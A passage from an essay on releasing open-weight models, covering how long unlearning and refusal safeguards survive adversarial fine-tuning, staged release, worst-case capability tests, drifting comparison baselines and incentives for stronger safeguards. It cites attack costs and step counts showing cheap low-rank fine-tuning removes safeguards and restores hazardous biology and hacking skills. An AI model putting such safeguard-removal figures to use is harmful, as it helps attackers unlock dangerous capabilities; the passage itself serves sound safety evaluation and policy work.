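| Training on unrelated text | The knowledge returns after 1,000 steps | It suppresses the knowledge but has not removed it |
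| Side effects | The mathematics score falls by 12 points | It does so at a noticeable cost |
| Undefended baseline | Ordinary unlearning lasts 50 steps | It lasts ten times as long as ordinary unlearning |
| Independent adaptive attack | Training all the weights succeeds after 300 steps | It lasts six times as long |

An honest version of the claim would be: "In the best attacks independent testers found, restoring the model's exam score took 300 steps of full fine-tuning or 100 steps of low-rank fine-tuning, compared with 50 steps after ordinary unlearning. The defence also lowered the model's mathematics score by 12 points."

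Other researchers could learn from that sentence and try to improve on it. But an attacker can choose the low-rank method, and at $20 per 1,000 steps, the defence then raises the cost of an attack only from $1 to $2. Even if the model were a hundred times more expensive to train, the difference would be about $100. The developer should therefore decide as if the safeguard were absent.

### Releasing in stages

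Developers can get some evidence only by letting people use a model. In a staged release, the developer gives limited access first and widens it as results come in. Casper and colleagues value this because the developer can notice unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans before releasing the weights.

Thinking Machines mentions three intermediate options: access through a monitored API, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, and access for vetted defenders. Hosted fine-tuning is especially useful for learning about tampering, because the developer can see whether customers' ordinary training accidentally weakens the safeguards and can invite testers to weaken them on purpose. The developer can still shut off all access as long as nobody can download the modified weights.

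The company staged the release of one of its own models this way. On 15 July 2026, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Inkling-Small, a smaller version of Inkling, was available as a preview and that its weights would follow after testing. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the release date as 30 July. The public had no intermediate stage with the full Inkling, which became available for download and for hosted fine-tuning on the same day.

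Two weeks is enough for planned tests but short for discovering new attacks. The quickest re-test described earlier appeared four months after the durability claim it tested. Seeing no misuse during the preview is also weak evidence that none will follow release, because an attacker who expects the weights within days has good reason to wait and avoid being watched.

Whether a longer stage is worthwhile depends on what it might reveal. Let *q* be the probability that it uncovers a problem serious enough to stop the release, *L* the loss this would prevent and *K* the cost of the delay. The stage pays off when:

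*q · L > K*

With a 5 percent chance of finding such a problem, a stage is worthwhile if the loss would be more than 20 times the loss from waiting. But *q* is zero if the developer will publish the weights whatever it finds. The developer should therefore write down in advance which results would stop the release, ideally where outsiders can see them, because the preview is otherwise mainly publicity.

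### When a worst-case test is too weak

Worst-case testing has the same weakness as a durability claim. Testers can try only some ways of making a model dangerous, so the most dangerous version they produce sets only a lower bound on how dangerous an attacker could make it. If their training fails to make the model more dangerous, they may have reached its limit or they may have trained it badly. The developer running the test also hopes for a low score, much as researchers who propose a defence hope that attacks on it will fail.

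Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training data were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly simple tools and did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. Further training alone made GLM-5.3 far better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which suggests how much a tester could miss.

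Even so, relying on an imperfect worst-case test usually risks a smaller error than relying on refusals. On the long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the human experts' score of about 20 percent. A developer that relied on the score of zero would have missed all of that capability. Running the fine-tuning test would have limited the error to whatever further training could add.

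Testers can reduce the danger by plotting capability against their effort. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, they have not found the worst case. OpenAI's researchers did some of this. Taking the most common of many answers did not improve the biology scores, which suggests that extra computing of that kind would not have helped an attacker. They also estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of professional hacking puzzles given 367 attempts at each. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but impractical for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

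The developer also needs a margin, because no curve can predict the effect of a better training method invented next year. If 60 points on a test marks the dangerous level and later methods might add 10, the developer should not release a model that scores above 50 today. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend setting lower thresholds for open models, because filters and monitoring can reduce some of the risk from a closed model. The size of the margin is a guess, however, and a developer that guesses too low cannot recall the weights.

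### When the baseline keeps rising

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Meta all compared their models with open ones that were already available. This is reasonable because withholding a model that gives attackers nothing new prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of it. But each model that is released joins the open models that later ones are compared with.

Suppose a score of 60 is dangerous, the best open model scores 40, and developers treat a 4-point difference as insignificant because their tests are too noisy to detect it reliably. If each new release scores 4 points higher than the last, the best open model will reach 60 after five releases, even though every developer could truthfully have reported that its model did not significantly advance the frontier.

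Wallace and colleagues warn about this sequence and say developers should also consider absolute risk. One remedy is to compare every release with the open models of the starting year. The fifth release would then score 20 points higher than those models, which is clearly significant. A fixed limit on the model's score with the safeguard removed would also work, though one developer's restraint achieves less if others keep releasing models.

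Comparison with a closed model has a similar problem. In 2025 it was reassuring that gpt-oss was worse at hacking than o3, because o3 was well below OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 2026 the company's new model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the level above High. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find new software vulnerabilities and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, all without step-by-step human direction. An open model could now be considerably worse at hacking than OpenAI's best model and still be dangerous.

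### The incentive to build better safeguards

If developers gave safeguards no credit, companies might stop paying for research on them, since resistance to tampering already brings a company little commercial benefit. A safeguard that experts can remove is still useful against casual misuse, so a developer that dropped it because it failed a worst-case test would make the model worse for no gain.

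A strict test can give companies with dangerous models more incentive to develop strong safeguards. A company that can get a release approved with a weak safeguard has little reason to develop a better one. Under a strict test, a company whose model is too dangerous without its safeguard can release it only by making the model less capable of harm or by finding a safeguard that survives serious attack. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High threshold if progress continues. They list methods that prevent harmful fine-tuning, including TAR, among the approaches developers will probably need to advance.

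A worst-case test also lets developers count whatever protection survives the attack. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half. To test whether this helped, the researchers removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut, and compared them. The two scored about the same on biology, so OpenAI could not count the filtering in favour of release. If the filtering had worked as well as the stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, the fine-tuned gpt-oss should have scored lower, and OpenAI could have counted that reduction.
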